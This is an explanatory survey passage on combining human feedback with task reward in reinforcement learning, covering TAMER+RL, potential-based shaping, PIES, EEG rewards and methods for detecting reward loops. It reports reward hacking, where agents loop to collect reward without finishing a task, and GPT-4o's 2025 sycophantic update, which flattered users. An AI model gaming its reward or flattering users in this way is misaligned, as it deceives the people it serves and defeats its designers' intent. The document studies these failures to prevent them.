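The exact optimal advantage is safe to use as a reward, whatever the value of γ, as explained earlier. More generally, the article proves that if a function's highest value in every state is 0, the agent gets the same policy whether it maximizes the sum of the function's values or takes the highest-valued action in each state. Mistaking such a function for a reward only adds unnecessary computation and practice.

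A learned function rarely has a maximum of exactly 0. As in Pref-GUIDE, comparisons leave a constant undetermined, so training might equally well produce +1.2 for right and −0.8 for left. A step right and back left then earns +0.4, and the corridor agent loops forever at γ = 1. Any constant above 1 makes this loop's total reward positive. With a constant below 1, every loop loses reward and the agent finishes. But negative loops are harmful in tasks where the best policy never ends the episode, because the agent can avoid further losses by ending it.

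Knox and his co-authors tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, with simulated preferences based on regret. In each run, they compared an agent that added up the learned values with one that took the action with the highest value. The two performed equally well in all but 75 runs. In 73 of those, the total reward of the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

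These results help explain why the usual method often works even though its assumption about people is doubtful. The method still isn't safe, because a designer can't easily tell in advance whether the learned function will contain a positive loop. The results also don't show how often real people's comparisons lead to such a loop, since a formula generated every preference.

The designer can reduce the danger by including clips that continue after the end of an episode, with the agent remaining in a final state at zero reward. These clips give the learned values a fixed reference point. In the experiments, they moved the maximum value in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Subtracting each state's maximum would make it exactly 0, but the article advises against this because it could change the best policy if people had actually been comparing total reward. If the designer is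 confident that people compare by regret, the simplest solution is to take the action with the highest learned value, without adding the values up.

The developers of ChatGPT and similar systems did something equivalent. They trained a scoring model on people's comparisons of replies, then trained the language model to maximise the score of each reply separately, as if γ were 0, although a conversation has many turns. This is correct if the scores are optimal advantages, which already take later turns into account, but hard to justify if they are rewards, because a reply can affect the rest of the conversation. A designer who added up the scores over whole conversations would need to know the missing constant. If the constant were too high, the language model could get a higher total by prolonging a conversation than by resolving the user's problem.

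## Adding human reward to a task reward

In Tetris, TAMER agents learned quickly and then levelled off, while programs that learned from the game's own score started slowly but ended far ahead. A designer who has a task reward can try to get both advantages by using human signals to guide the agent early in training and the task reward to determine its final policy. Potential-based shaping guarantees that the extra signals leave the best policy unchanged, but people's signals rarely have the required form, so researchers have looked for other ways to add them.

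### Eight combinations in Mountain Car

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight ways to combine human reward with a task reward, an approach they call TAMER+RL. A person first trains a TAMER agent, which produces a model Ĥ(s, a) of that person's rewards. After the person stops giving rewards, a second agent learns from the task reward R with Sarsa(λ), which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of each action's value. In the table, c is a constant, and w is a weight that shrinks during training.

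| Method | How it uses Ĥ | Total reward compared with Sarsa(λ) alone |
|---|---|---|
| Add to the reward | R′ = R + wĤ(s, a) | higher |
| Extra feature | Ĥ(s, a) becomes one more input to Q | lower |
| Starting values | Q starts close to cĤ(s, a) | not consistently higher |
| Add to action values | Q′ = Q + cĤ(s, a), for choosing and for learning | higher |
| Extra action | the agent gets one more action, "do what TAMER would do" | higher with one trainer's model, much lower with the other's |
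| Bias the choice | a = argmaxₐ [Q(s, a) + wĤ(s, a)], for choosing only | highest |
| Share control | with probability p, take TAMER's action; otherwise choose as usual | second highest |
| Potential | R′ = R + c × (change in Φ), with Φ(s) = maxₐ Ĥ(s, a) | little different |

Knox and Stone wanted the human model's influence to fade, so that the task reward alone would determine the final policy. They multiplied w and p by 0.98 after each episode, which halves them about every 34 episodes.

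The method that adds cĤ to the action values has no such schedule, but experience can still correct it. The agent uses the sum Q + cĤ both to choose actions and to calculate its learning errors. If it stores a separate estimate for each state and action, it therefore learns exactly as if its estimates had started at cĤ, and the task reward then overwrites those starting values.

Knox and Stone tested on Mountain Car, using two of the nineteen trainers' reward models from 2009, one from a typical trainer and one from the most successful. They ran each combination at least 30 times, for 500 episodes each time.

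Biasing the choice earned the most total reward with both models. With the typical trainer's model, several combinations beat both Sarsa(λ) and the TAMER agent. The best trainer's TAMER agent was harder to beat, and only two methods, biasing the choice and sharing control, earned more over the whole run. Knox and Stone also let Sarsa(λ) learn alone for 1,000 episodes. Almost all the combinations that had beaten it after 500 episodes were still ahead, so the human model did more than save the agent some early practice.

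These results are somewhat optimistic, because Knox and Stone tried four to six values of w or c for each method that needed one and reported the results for the best one. A designer who can't run such a search may see smaller gains.

The potential-based method, the only one of the eight derived from the shaping theorem, had the least effect. It uses the trainer's reward for the best action in a state as that state's potential. In the corridor, this is +1 in cells 1, 2 and 3, so moving between them doesn't change the potential. Knox and Stone conclude that trainers' signals mostly compare the actions available in a state and contain little information about which states are better. They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about which states are better.

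### Good advice and optimistic starting values

How well the combinations performed also depended on the agent's starting estimates. Sarsa(λ) alone did best when every estimate started at 0. Zero is an optimistic estimate in Mountain Car, where all true values are negative, and this optimism makes the agent explore.

With human guidance, almost every combination did better when the value estimates started at about −120, roughly the return of a policy that takes 120 steps to reach the top. If the estimates start at 0, trying an action can only lower its estimate. The human model makes the agent try the good actions first, so they soon look worse than the bad ones, and the agent has to try the bad ones to learn that they are overvalued. If the estimates start at −120, good actions tend to gain value when the agent takes them. A designer who adds a human model to an existing agent may therefore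 have to change how that agent explores.

### Why biasing the choice is safer than changing the reward

In the corridor with γ = 1, a task reward of −0.2 per move is too weak to stop the agent from looping if the designer adds the trainer's signals at full weight. If the designer multiplies the signals by a weight w, a step right and back left gives a total reward of 0.5w − 0.4, which is negative once w drops below 0.8. If w starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.98 after each episode, this takes twelve episodes. But a looping agent never finishes an episode, so w would not shrink unless the designer added a time limit.

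If the human model only biases the choice, the agent compares these scores in cell 3:

right: −0.2 + 1w
left: −0.6 − 0.5w

The first number in each line is the best possible task return after that move. Moving right scores higher at every weight. As with TAMER, the comparison excludes the trainer's signals for later moves, so human reward can't build up around a loop, and her constant surplus of 1 cancels out.

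The methods also differ in what the agent has learned by the time the human influence ends. If human reward is added to the task reward, the agent's estimates mix the two, and it needs new experience to correct them as w shrinks. If human reward only biases the choice of actions, the agent learns its estimates from the task reward alone. With Q-learning, these estimates approach the optimal values however the agent chooses its actions, provided it tries every action often enough. Sarsa(λ) estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including the bias, so its estimates approach the optimal values only as the bias disappears.

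Biasing the agent's choice with human reward is safe against bad advice only if the weight w fades over time. Suppose the trainer wrongly gives +1 for left and −0.5 for right in cell 3. The agent then turns back whenever w is above about 0.27, however accurate its estimates are.

Sharing control, like biasing the choice, has the advantage that the human model affects only what the agent does. It is cruder, because on each step the human model either determines the action alone or has no effect. With biasing, a large difference in the task estimates can outweigh the trainer's influence. Knox and Stone suggest that this gentler influence explains why biasing earned more total reward, although the two methods performed about equally well in the last 100 episodes.

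### Learning from both rewards at once

In the 2010 experiment, the trainer finished before the agent began to learn from the task reward. In *Reinforcement learning from simultaneous human and MDP reward* (2012), Knox and Stone let the trainer step in at any time. If the human model's weight shrank on a fixed schedule, a trainer who returned late would have almost no influence. Their new algorithm therefore adjusts the model's influence over time and separately for different states and actions.

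They also tested the four successful combinations on a second task, cart-pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2021) report in *Policy invariant explicit shaping* that biasing the choice and sharing control again worked best. Both tasks are small control problems with a few state variables, so the results don't show how the methods compare in larger ones.

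DQN-TAMER, which Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues introduced in 2018, extended the idea to neural networks. One network learns action values from the task reward, and another predicts human reward as in Deep TAMER. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum of the two, so the predicted human reward again biases the choice of action. In a demonstration, the agent explored a maze while a camera captured the trainer's facial expressions, which served as feedback.

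### Translating advice into a potential

Fading protects the agent from bad advice but eventually discards good advice too. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) tried to keep the advice in place by translating any reward function into potential-based form.

People usually give advice about actions, so a potential that depends only on the state is a poor fit. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan had extended the theorem in 2003 to potentials that depend on both state and action:

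F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a′ is the action the agent takes in the next state. The shaping rewards still cancel, leaving Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). Because this shift can differ between actions, it can change how they rank. The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action.

Such a potential is hard to write by hand. Suppose an expert wants to encourage one action in one state and gives that pair a potential of 1, with 0 everywhere else. With γ = 1, the agent that takes the action receives 0 − 1 = −1 from the potential, which discourages the action. The expert could fix this by raising the potential of whatever comes next, but she would need to know how the environment works.

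Harutyunyan and colleagues let the agent learn the potential instead. Let R†(s, a) be the advice, written as a reward. They want a Φ whose shaping reward equals it:

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a)

Moving the terms around gives

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

This is the equation for an action value when the reward is −R†. The agent can therefore learn Φ in the same way as Q, from the advice with its sign reversed, while it learns the task. The method is called dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), because the potential changes as the agent learns. The shaping reward at time t uses the latest estimates:

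Fₜ₊₁ = γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a)

Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that these rewards add up to −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the potential at the start of training. If every potential started at 0, the agent would have nothing to add back and could choose the action with the highest Q′.

Their first experiment resembled the case of the bicycle that rode in circles. An agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the advice gave +1 for each move right or down and 0 for each move left or up. When they added the advice directly to the reward, the agent found a loop and took longer and longer to finish. With DPBA, it learned considerably faster than an agent without advice.

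In cart-pole, the advice rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. Episodes lasted at most 10,000 steps. Over the last tenth of training, the DPBA agent balanced the pole for 9,982 steps on average, compared with 9,511 when the advice was added directly to the reward and 5,115 without advice. These figures use the best discount factor for each method. With γ = 0.8 for all three, the averages were 8,662, 6,357 and 5,115, respectively. Adding the advice directly did much less harm here than in the grid, because an agent that keeps collecting reward here also keeps the pole up.

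Both experiments used good advice. An agent that follows good advice performs well whether or not the method protects it from bad advice, so the experiments couldn't test the claim that the best policy stays the same.

### The error in the proof

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that the claim is false. To find the effect of shaping on an action value, one has to add up the shaping rewards from the moment t when the agent takes action a in state s:

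[γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a)] + γ[γΦₜ₊₂(s″, a″) − Φₜ₊₁(s′, a′)] + …

The later terms cancel in pairs, as in ordinary potential-based shaping, and only −Φₜ(s, a) remains. The shaped action value is therefore

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

Harutyunyan and colleagues started their sum at time 0, which gives −Φ₀(s, a). That is correct only for the first action of training. By the time the agent returns to a state, Φ is usually no longer 0, so the agent has an uncorrected bias towards some actions. A changing potential that depends only on the state would not cause this bias.

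How the agent learns Φ determines the direction of the bias. Φ adds up the advice with its sign reversed, so −Φ is the total discounted advice the agent can expect after an action. An agent that chooses by Q′ therefore maximises the task return plus the advice return, just as it would if the designer had added the advice directly to the reward.

The claim of invariance conflicts with Harutyunyan and colleagues' own proof that, once Φ converges, the shaping reward equals the advice on average. Arbitrary advice can change the best policy, so a shaping reward that equals it on average can too.

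Behboudian and colleagues tested the method with bad advice in a two-by-two grid. The route to the goal takes three moves (right, up and left), so the task is like the four-cell corridor bent into a square. Reaching the goal earns 1, other moves earn 0, and γ = 0.3. A bad adviser gives +1 for every move away from the goal. From the cell next to the goal, finishing earns 1. Stepping back also earns 1, from the adviser, and lets the agent collect more, for a discounted total of about 1.33 if it never finishes.

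The DPBA agent failed to find the shortest route in this grid, even when Behboudian and colleagues made it explore more at the start. When they corrected the method by adding the current potential Φₜ back at each choice, the agent found the route despite the bad advice.

Another problem was that, with a good adviser who gave +1 for each move towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. This happened because the potentials kept changing during learning. For moving right in the first cell, the potential was −0.09 after 10 episodes, −0.56 after 30 and −0.97 after 60. The agent's stored Q′ reflects the shaping rewards it received earlier, when the potential was closer to 0, but the correction uses the latest, more negative value. As the agent learns more about good advice, the corrected score of the advised action therefore falls, and the agent needs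 more experience to raise it again. The agent began to find the best policy after about 50 episodes, when the potentials had nearly stopped changing.

Even a perfect correction wouldn't have helped, because DPBA's potential starts at 0, which would leave the agent without the head start that a fixed potential gives.

### Explicit shaping that fades to zero

Behboudian and colleagues replaced DPBA with policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns Q from the task reward alone and Φ from the advice as before, and combines them only when it chooses an action:

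a = argmaxₐ [Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)]

The minus sign is there because Φ contains the advice with its sign reversed. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner, which finds the best policy under the usual conditions, whatever the advice was.

In the small grid, PIES found the best route with either adviser. Good advice helped only slightly, because the task takes few episodes to learn even without it. In the 20-by-20 grid and in cart-pole, PIES with good advice learned faster than both Sarsa and the corrected DPBA. Behboudian and colleagues reported the same result for Mountain Car in the 2021 version of the work.

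The best value of C depends on how good the advice is. In the small grid, it was 50 for good advice and 5 for bad. A designer usually doesn't know in advance whether the advice is good. A poor choice slowed learning but didn't change the final result, because even with bad advice and C = 50, the agent recovered soon after the influence ended.

PIES is similar to Knox and Stone's biased choice, but it biases the agent by the total advice the agent expects to receive in future, whereas Ĥ predicts only the immediate human reward. Behboudian and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the agent considers the long-term effects of following advice. It could be a disadvantage with a real trainer, because PIES adds up her signals again. Suppose the corridor trainer is teaching an agent that otherwise always moves right, with γ = 0.9. From cell 3, finishing brings +1 of human reward, while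 turning back and then walking to the goal brings −0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.21. While ξ is large, a PIES agent may therefore turn back unless the task reward outweighs the difference. An agent biased by Ĥ compares only the immediate rewards, +1 and −0.5, so its bias favours finishing.

In all of these experiments, the advice came from fixed formulas rather than people. It was never late and always followed the same standard, so the results don't show how well either method works with a trainer who responds late and whose standards change.

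### Taking the extra reward back at the end

PIES preserves the best policy by switching the advice off for the last part of training. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, by Forbes and colleagues, objects that the designer then has to trade the benefits of the advice against its risks. It offers a way to leave an arbitrary extra reward switched on throughout. The agent receives the reward as usual until the last step of an episode, and on that step it loses everything it has gained from it:

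last extra reward = −Σ γ^(n+1−N) Fₙ, summed over all earlier steps n

N is the number of steps in the episode. The powers of γ cancel the effect of discounting, so the extra rewards have a total discounted value of 0. In the corridor with γ = 1, an agent that takes the direct route receives +1, +1 and then −2. If it first turns back once in cell 3, it receives +1, +1, −0.5, +1 and then −2.5, which also add up to 0, so the loop gains it nothing.

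The article proves that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged if no extra reward depends on actions the agent takes later. This condition is much weaker than requiring a potential function, and it allows rewards to depend on everything the agent has done so far, including in earlier episodes. A trainer's signals could therefore meet the condition even if her standards drift. They might no longer meet it if the designer assigns each signal to an earlier action to correct for the trainer's delay, because the signal could then depend on what the agent did just after that action.

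Forbes and colleagues designed the method for intrinsic motivation (bonuses that a program gives an agent for exploring) and did not test it on human feedback. In one experiment, an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it got a bonus for going to places it had rarely visited. They also tried a normalised version that subtracts the average bonus at each step, which keeps the final deduction close to 0 on average. The table shows the results with the largest bonus.

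| Extra reward | Training steps until the agent solved the task reliably | Average episode length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Deducted at the end | never | – |
| Deducted at the end, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| None | never | – |

At the smallest bonus size, which rarely changed the best policy, agents reached a solution slightly sooner with the ordinary bonus than with the normalised version (1.46 million steps compared with 1.67 million).

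The version without normalisation has the same guarantee but never solved the task with the largest bonus. Forbes and colleagues attribute this to the large deduction, which teaches the agent that places near the end of an episode, including the goal, are bad. A trainer who praised the agent often along the way would create the same problem, because more praise would mean a larger deduction on arrival. The best policy stays the same in theory, but the agent may not find it in a reasonable time.

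### Rewards from brain activity

Many recent systems simply add the human signal to the task reward with a fixed weight, or with no weight at all, as GUIDE does with its ratings. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, took the human signal from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A person who notices a mistake produces a characteristic response called an error-related potential. (It has nothing to do with potential functions.) A neural network estimates the probability p that a recording contains this response, and the agent receives

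total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

The agent controlled a simulated seven-joint robot arm that had to carry an object past obstacles to a goal. The task reward depended only on success and collisions. Kim and colleagues tried five values of the weight α.

| Weight α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
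| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

Success was highest at a weight of 0.3, and at 0.5 the agent did worse than with no human signal. The standard deviations of the success rates are between 32 and 45 percentage points, so the order of the middle weights may be due to chance. In Kim and colleagues' figures, only a weight of 0.3 reduced collisions, and only slightly, although they write that small and moderate weights did so.

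They attribute the failure at 0.5 to noise in the brain signals, which at a high weight pushes the agent towards overcautious movement. The reward itself could also contribute, because the agent receives a small amount for every step where the network puts the probability of an error below one half, whether or not it gets closer to the goal. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

During training, Kim and colleagues replayed recordings from an earlier public dataset, in which twelve people had watched a different robot rather than the simulated arm. The article doesn't explain how they matched a response to that robot's mistake with the arm's current action. The results are therefore weak evidence that a person could train the arm by watching it.

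The same laboratory found a different best weight in a similar task. In a master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and got the highest returns at 0.7. Kim used the same recordings, but shorter training and a different formula for the human reward, 1 − p. This reward is never negative, so an agent could gain by delaying the end of an episode. But episodes in the thesis lasted 1,000 steps, and if none ended early, no policy would have gained much advantage this way.

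In the last third of training, agents with the brain signal succeeded in 39 per cent of episodes, agents with a detailed hand-written reward in 54 per cent, and agents with only the sparse task reward in none. The two studies suggest that a moderate human signal can help when the task reward is sparse, but a designer can't take the right weight for that signal from someone else's experiment.

Kim proposes starting with a low weight on the human reward and raising it during training, the opposite of what Knox and Stone and PIES do, because this reward is meant to change the best policy. People like a robot arm to keep its distance from obstacles, even if the route is longer, and the sparse task reward doesn't include this preference. A guarantee that the human reward leaves the best policy unchanged would therefore defeat its purpose. Without that guarantee, the designer depends on the human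 reward being right, and on its weight.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in GPT-4o

OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, that it released on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published its explanation in May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

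OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. It says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable replies, which probably increased the shift towards sycophancy.

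Adding a reward term can change which reply scores highest, even if the old terms stay the same. Suppose the existing rewards give an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9. With weight w on the ratings, the honest reply scores 1.0 + 0.2w and the flattering one 0.7 + 0.9w. The flattering reply scores higher only when w exceeds about 0.43, so a lower weight would leave the model's preference unchanged.

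The episode differs from interactive shaping because the ratings came from a great many users who were not trying to train the model. These users also judged single replies, so there was no loop of praise. The error was probably in the ratings, which measured whether users liked a reply and not whether it was good for them.

It is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The same update changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It didn't publish the new reward's weight or a comparison with a model trained without that reward, so outsiders can't tell whether the ratings alone would have caused the problem or whether a smaller weight would have prevented it.

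## Testing whether the trained agent does the task

The approval an agent collects is a poor guide to whether it does the task. Cobot's average reward fell even as it learned what its most active users had rewarded. The far-sighted Mountain Car agents collected more predicted human reward than the myopic ones but never reached the top. Designers therefore need tests that measure success without relying on the trainer's approval.

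### A separate measure of the task

The most direct test is to score the agent on the task at regular intervals and plot the score beside the human reward. The scoring can follow Muslimani and Taylor (2024), who in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* freeze the policy every 10,000 training steps, switch off random exploration and run ten episodes. They score these episodes by a task reward or success rate that the agent never learns from.

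If human reward rises while the task score falls, the agent is getting better at the wrong objective, and more training will probably make it worse. If the task score rises while human reward falls, there is less reason to worry, because a satisfied trainer may have stopped giving praise. If neither rises, the designer should suspect the learning algorithm before the trainer. Testing has to continue for as long as the agent keeps learning, since many of the Mountain Car agents did well at first and then collapsed.

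People often can't write a task reward, but they may still be able to write a yes-or-no test, such as whether the corridor agent enters cell 4 within ten moves. The test should include unfamiliar starting points and blocked routes, as Knox and Stone's maze tests did. If only a person can tell good behaviour from bad, someone other than the trainer should judge recordings of the agent, because the trainer's standards may have shifted as the agent's behaviour changed.

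A designer can also test the reward model before training an agent on it. Kharyal and colleagues report a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares how two reward functions, or a person and a reward function, rank the same recordings. Suppose three recordings show the corridor agent walking from cell 1 to cell 4 with no detour, one detour and two detours between cells 2 and 3. The trainer's signals add up to 3, 3.5 and 4, so they rank the recording with two detours highest. Anyone who wants the agent to arrive quickly would rank the recordings in the opposite order.

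### Searching the reward model for loops

Recordings only show loops that the agent has already found. In a small task, the designer can search for all loops by drawing each state as a point and each move as an arrow labelled with its predicted reward. The designer then reverses the sign of every reward to get the arrow's weight, so a loop with a positive total reward has a negative total weight. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, detects such loops. In the corridor, moving right from cell 2 has a weight of −1 and moving back has a weight of 0.5, so the algorithm detects a loop with a total weight of −0.5.

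When moves have random outcomes, the agent may be unable to follow a loop reliably. The designer can then run value iteration at γ = 1 and check whether the values keep growing. In the corridor, they grow by 0.5 every two sweeps, which is the total reward for going around the loop once.

Neither method works when the states are camera images, because there are too many to list. The designer can instead train a far-sighted agent on the frozen reward model and watch what it does. If the agent finds a loop, the danger is real, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out, because the agent may just have searched badly, like the weaker planner in the maze with the pit.

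The search should use the reward that the agent will maximise, including any task reward, because the task reward may be enough to remove a loop. For a myopic agent, the designer should instead check whether the model ranks the right action highest in each state.

### The closest potential-based reward

A search for loops shows where the agent could collect reward forever, but not which part of the trainer's signal is responsible. To isolate that part, the designer can look for the potential-based reward closest to the signal and subtract it from the signal.

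Jenner and colleagues give this step a mathematical basis by treating potential-based shaping as a gradient. On a hillside, the gradient describes how height changes from one place to the next. They define the gradient of a potential Φ, written grad Φ, as the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). They prove that, for a finite set of states, any reward R splits into two parts:

R = grad Φ + R′

The leftover R′ has zero divergence. With equal weights on all moves, this means that the rewards on the moves out of each state add up to γ times the rewards on the moves into it. R′ is also the smallest leftover that any potential can produce, measured by the sum of its squares. The designer can therefore find Φ by least squares, choosing it to minimise

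Σ [R(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′) + Φ(s)]²

Take only the two moves between cells 2 and 3, with γ = 1. Let d be the rise in potential from cell 2 to cell 3. A potential gives +d for moving right and −d for moving left, so the sum to minimise is

(1 − d)² + (−0.5 + d)²

It is smallest at d = 0.75, so the closest potential-based rewards are +0.75 and −0.75, which leaves a remainder of +0.25 on each move. The potential-based rewards cancel over a round trip, and the two remainders add up to the loop's total of +0.5.

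The table shows the fit extended to the whole corridor and repeated at γ = 0.9. In both fits, Φ is fixed at zero in cell 4, where the episode ends.

| Move | Signal | Closest potential-based reward (γ = 1) | Leftover (γ = 1) | Leftover (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | +1 | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.03 |
| 2 to 1 | −0.5 | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.03 |
| 2 to 3 | +1 | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| 3 to 2 | −0.5 | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.12 |
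| 3 to 4 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −0.03 |

The potential-based part of the signal doesn't affect which policy is best, so an agent trained on the remainder alone would have the same best policy as one trained on the full signal. The problem is visible in the γ = 1 column, where the agent gains 0.25 for every move that keeps the episode going and nothing for finishing.

The size of a leftover is a poor measure of how much harm it can do. At γ = 0.9 the leftovers are less than half as large, but the agent still does better by looping than by finishing. Starting from cell 3, their discounted total is about 1.08 if the agent loops forever and −0.03 if it finishes.

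A leftover can also be useful. Suppose the trainer gave the optimal advantages, 0 for right and −2 for left. The fit at γ = 1 would then leave −1 on each move between cells 2 and 3, a penalty for delay that pushes the agent towards the goal. The designer therefore must check which behaviour the leftover favours.

The weights determine how the fit divides the leftover among the moves. Jenner and colleagues allow a different weight for each move, and a designer might give more weight to moves that the trainer saw more often. If moving right from cell 2 has nine times the weight of moving back, the leftovers become +0.05 and +0.45. Their total is still +0.5, so at γ = 1 the designer can rely on the total around a loop more than on the value for any single move.

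Jenner and colleagues also describe a local test that needs no fit. They compare pairs of two-step paths with the same start and end, and call the difference in return the curl. Potential-based rewards always have zero curl, so a nonzero curl shows that a reward isn't potential-based. Zero curl proves that a reward is potential-based only if γ is below 1 and any two moves from a state can lead to a common state one step later. The corridor doesn't meet the second condition, because nothing leads out of cell 4. The only two paths to compare in the corridor are right-then-left and left-then-right from cell 2. At γ = 1, both earn +0.5, so the trainer's signal has zero curl even though it makes the agent loop.

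### Comparing two reward functions with EPIC

Researchers often want to know how far a learned reward function is from a known one, or whether two trainers taught the same thing. Subtracting one function from the other would exaggerate the difference, because reward functions that differ only by a potential have the same best policies. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes potentials before comparing the functions.

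EPIC first converts each reward function into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from distributions that the designer chooses. If R contains a potential-based term, the three averages cancel it exactly. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and turns it into a distance:

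distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that rise and fall together in exact proportion and 1 for exact opposites. Computing it requires no training. Gleave and colleagues found that a learned reward's distance from the true one predicted how well agents trained on it performed, even in environments they had not seen.

However, EPIC would not detect the corridor trainer's mistake. Her signal equals 0.75 times the optimal advantage, plus 1, and EPIC ignores both the multiplier and the constant. If the comparison covers only moves before the end of the episode, the distance between the two is 0. Yet at γ = 1 the optimal advantage sends the agent to the goal, while her signal makes it loop. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) counts adding a constant among the changes that preserve the best policy, but in an episodic task it can change that policy.

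Another problem is that the random draws pair states without checking whether one can follow the other, so EPIC would need the trainer's reward for jumping from cell 1 to cell 4. Jenner and colleagues object that such impossible moves can make the distance unreasonably large, and their own standard form uses only possible moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward model's predictions for these moves are also unreliable, because the moves are unlike anything in its training data.

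Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. But *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. A designer can use EPIC to compare reward models, but still has to test the agent's behaviour.

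### What simulated trainers leave out

The results of all these tests apply to one agent and the feedback it received. Whether they hold for other users depends on who gave that feedback. Researchers often use a simulated trainer because it is cheap and they can control its errors.

A program can simulate a person's mistakes by pressing the wrong key at random, but people's mistakes are more systematic. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe research in which people gave less feedback over time and became less positive as they tired. Reaction times also vary, and less keen users take longer to decide. A simulation with a fixed delay and error rate omits these effects, along with people's tendency to judge an action by what the agent did before.

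Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of learning from preferences, published between 2012 and 2024, and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms on people other than the authors. Of those, only 41 per cent, or at most about nine studies, included non-experts. None described its participants in enough detail to show whom the results might apply to. The survey covers comparisons between recordings, not live approval, so the figures for interactive shaping may differ.

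Muslimani and Taylor also tested their method, SDP, with 16 people. SDP labels random behaviour with the lowest possible reward, so the reward model can recognise bad behaviour before anyone gives feedback. In simulation, it significantly improved four existing algorithms in 23 of 36 comparisons and never made them significantly worse. When people gave the feedback, SDP beat one of those algorithms on both tasks, in either learning speed or final performance. On the task of swinging up and balancing a pole, it did about as well with people as with a simulated trainer.

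This is encouraging, but the tasks were chosen to need few comparisons, and 12 of the 16 participants had a background in AI or machine learning. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences by gender, age or education, but with so few participants they could easily have missed some.

### Shaping methods compared with real people

*Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used both simulated trainers and people to compare four of Knox and Stone's ways of combining the trainer's signals with task reward: biasing the choice of action, sharing control, adding the signals to the reward, and adding them to the action values. A fifth, adaptive method chose one of the four for each episode, favouring those that had earned more task reward.

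Ten volunteers trained each agent five times, on cart-pole and the small Pac-Man game from Griffith and colleagues' experiments. Each run took an hour or more. In Pac-Man, agents that used biasing or shared control generally learned faster than agents that used the two methods that change rewards or values, as in Knox and Stone's experiments. The adaptive method did best and chose biasing most often. In cart-pole, the four basic methods were only slightly better than learning without a person.

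This ranking failed with some of the simulated trainers. In cart-pole, when a trainer advised on every step but was right only half the time, all four methods did badly, and the agent that shared control never settled on a policy. At 51 per cent accuracy, the method that adds signals to the reward did slightly better than an agent learning alone. But when Yu and colleagues made each signal ten times as large, that method and the one that changes action values got much worse, even with few errors. A designer who expects many mistakes can't assume that biasing or sharing control is the safer choice.

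In Pac-Man, people trained better agents than the simulated trainer did. The program compared the agent's actions with one winning policy and marked every departure as wrong, even when it was another way to win. It seldom marked moves towards the ghost as right, while people sometimes approved them so that the agent would reach food sooner. Yu and colleagues note that an earlier study of policy shaping had found the same. Results with a flawless simulated trainer are therefore not an upper limit on what people can achieve.

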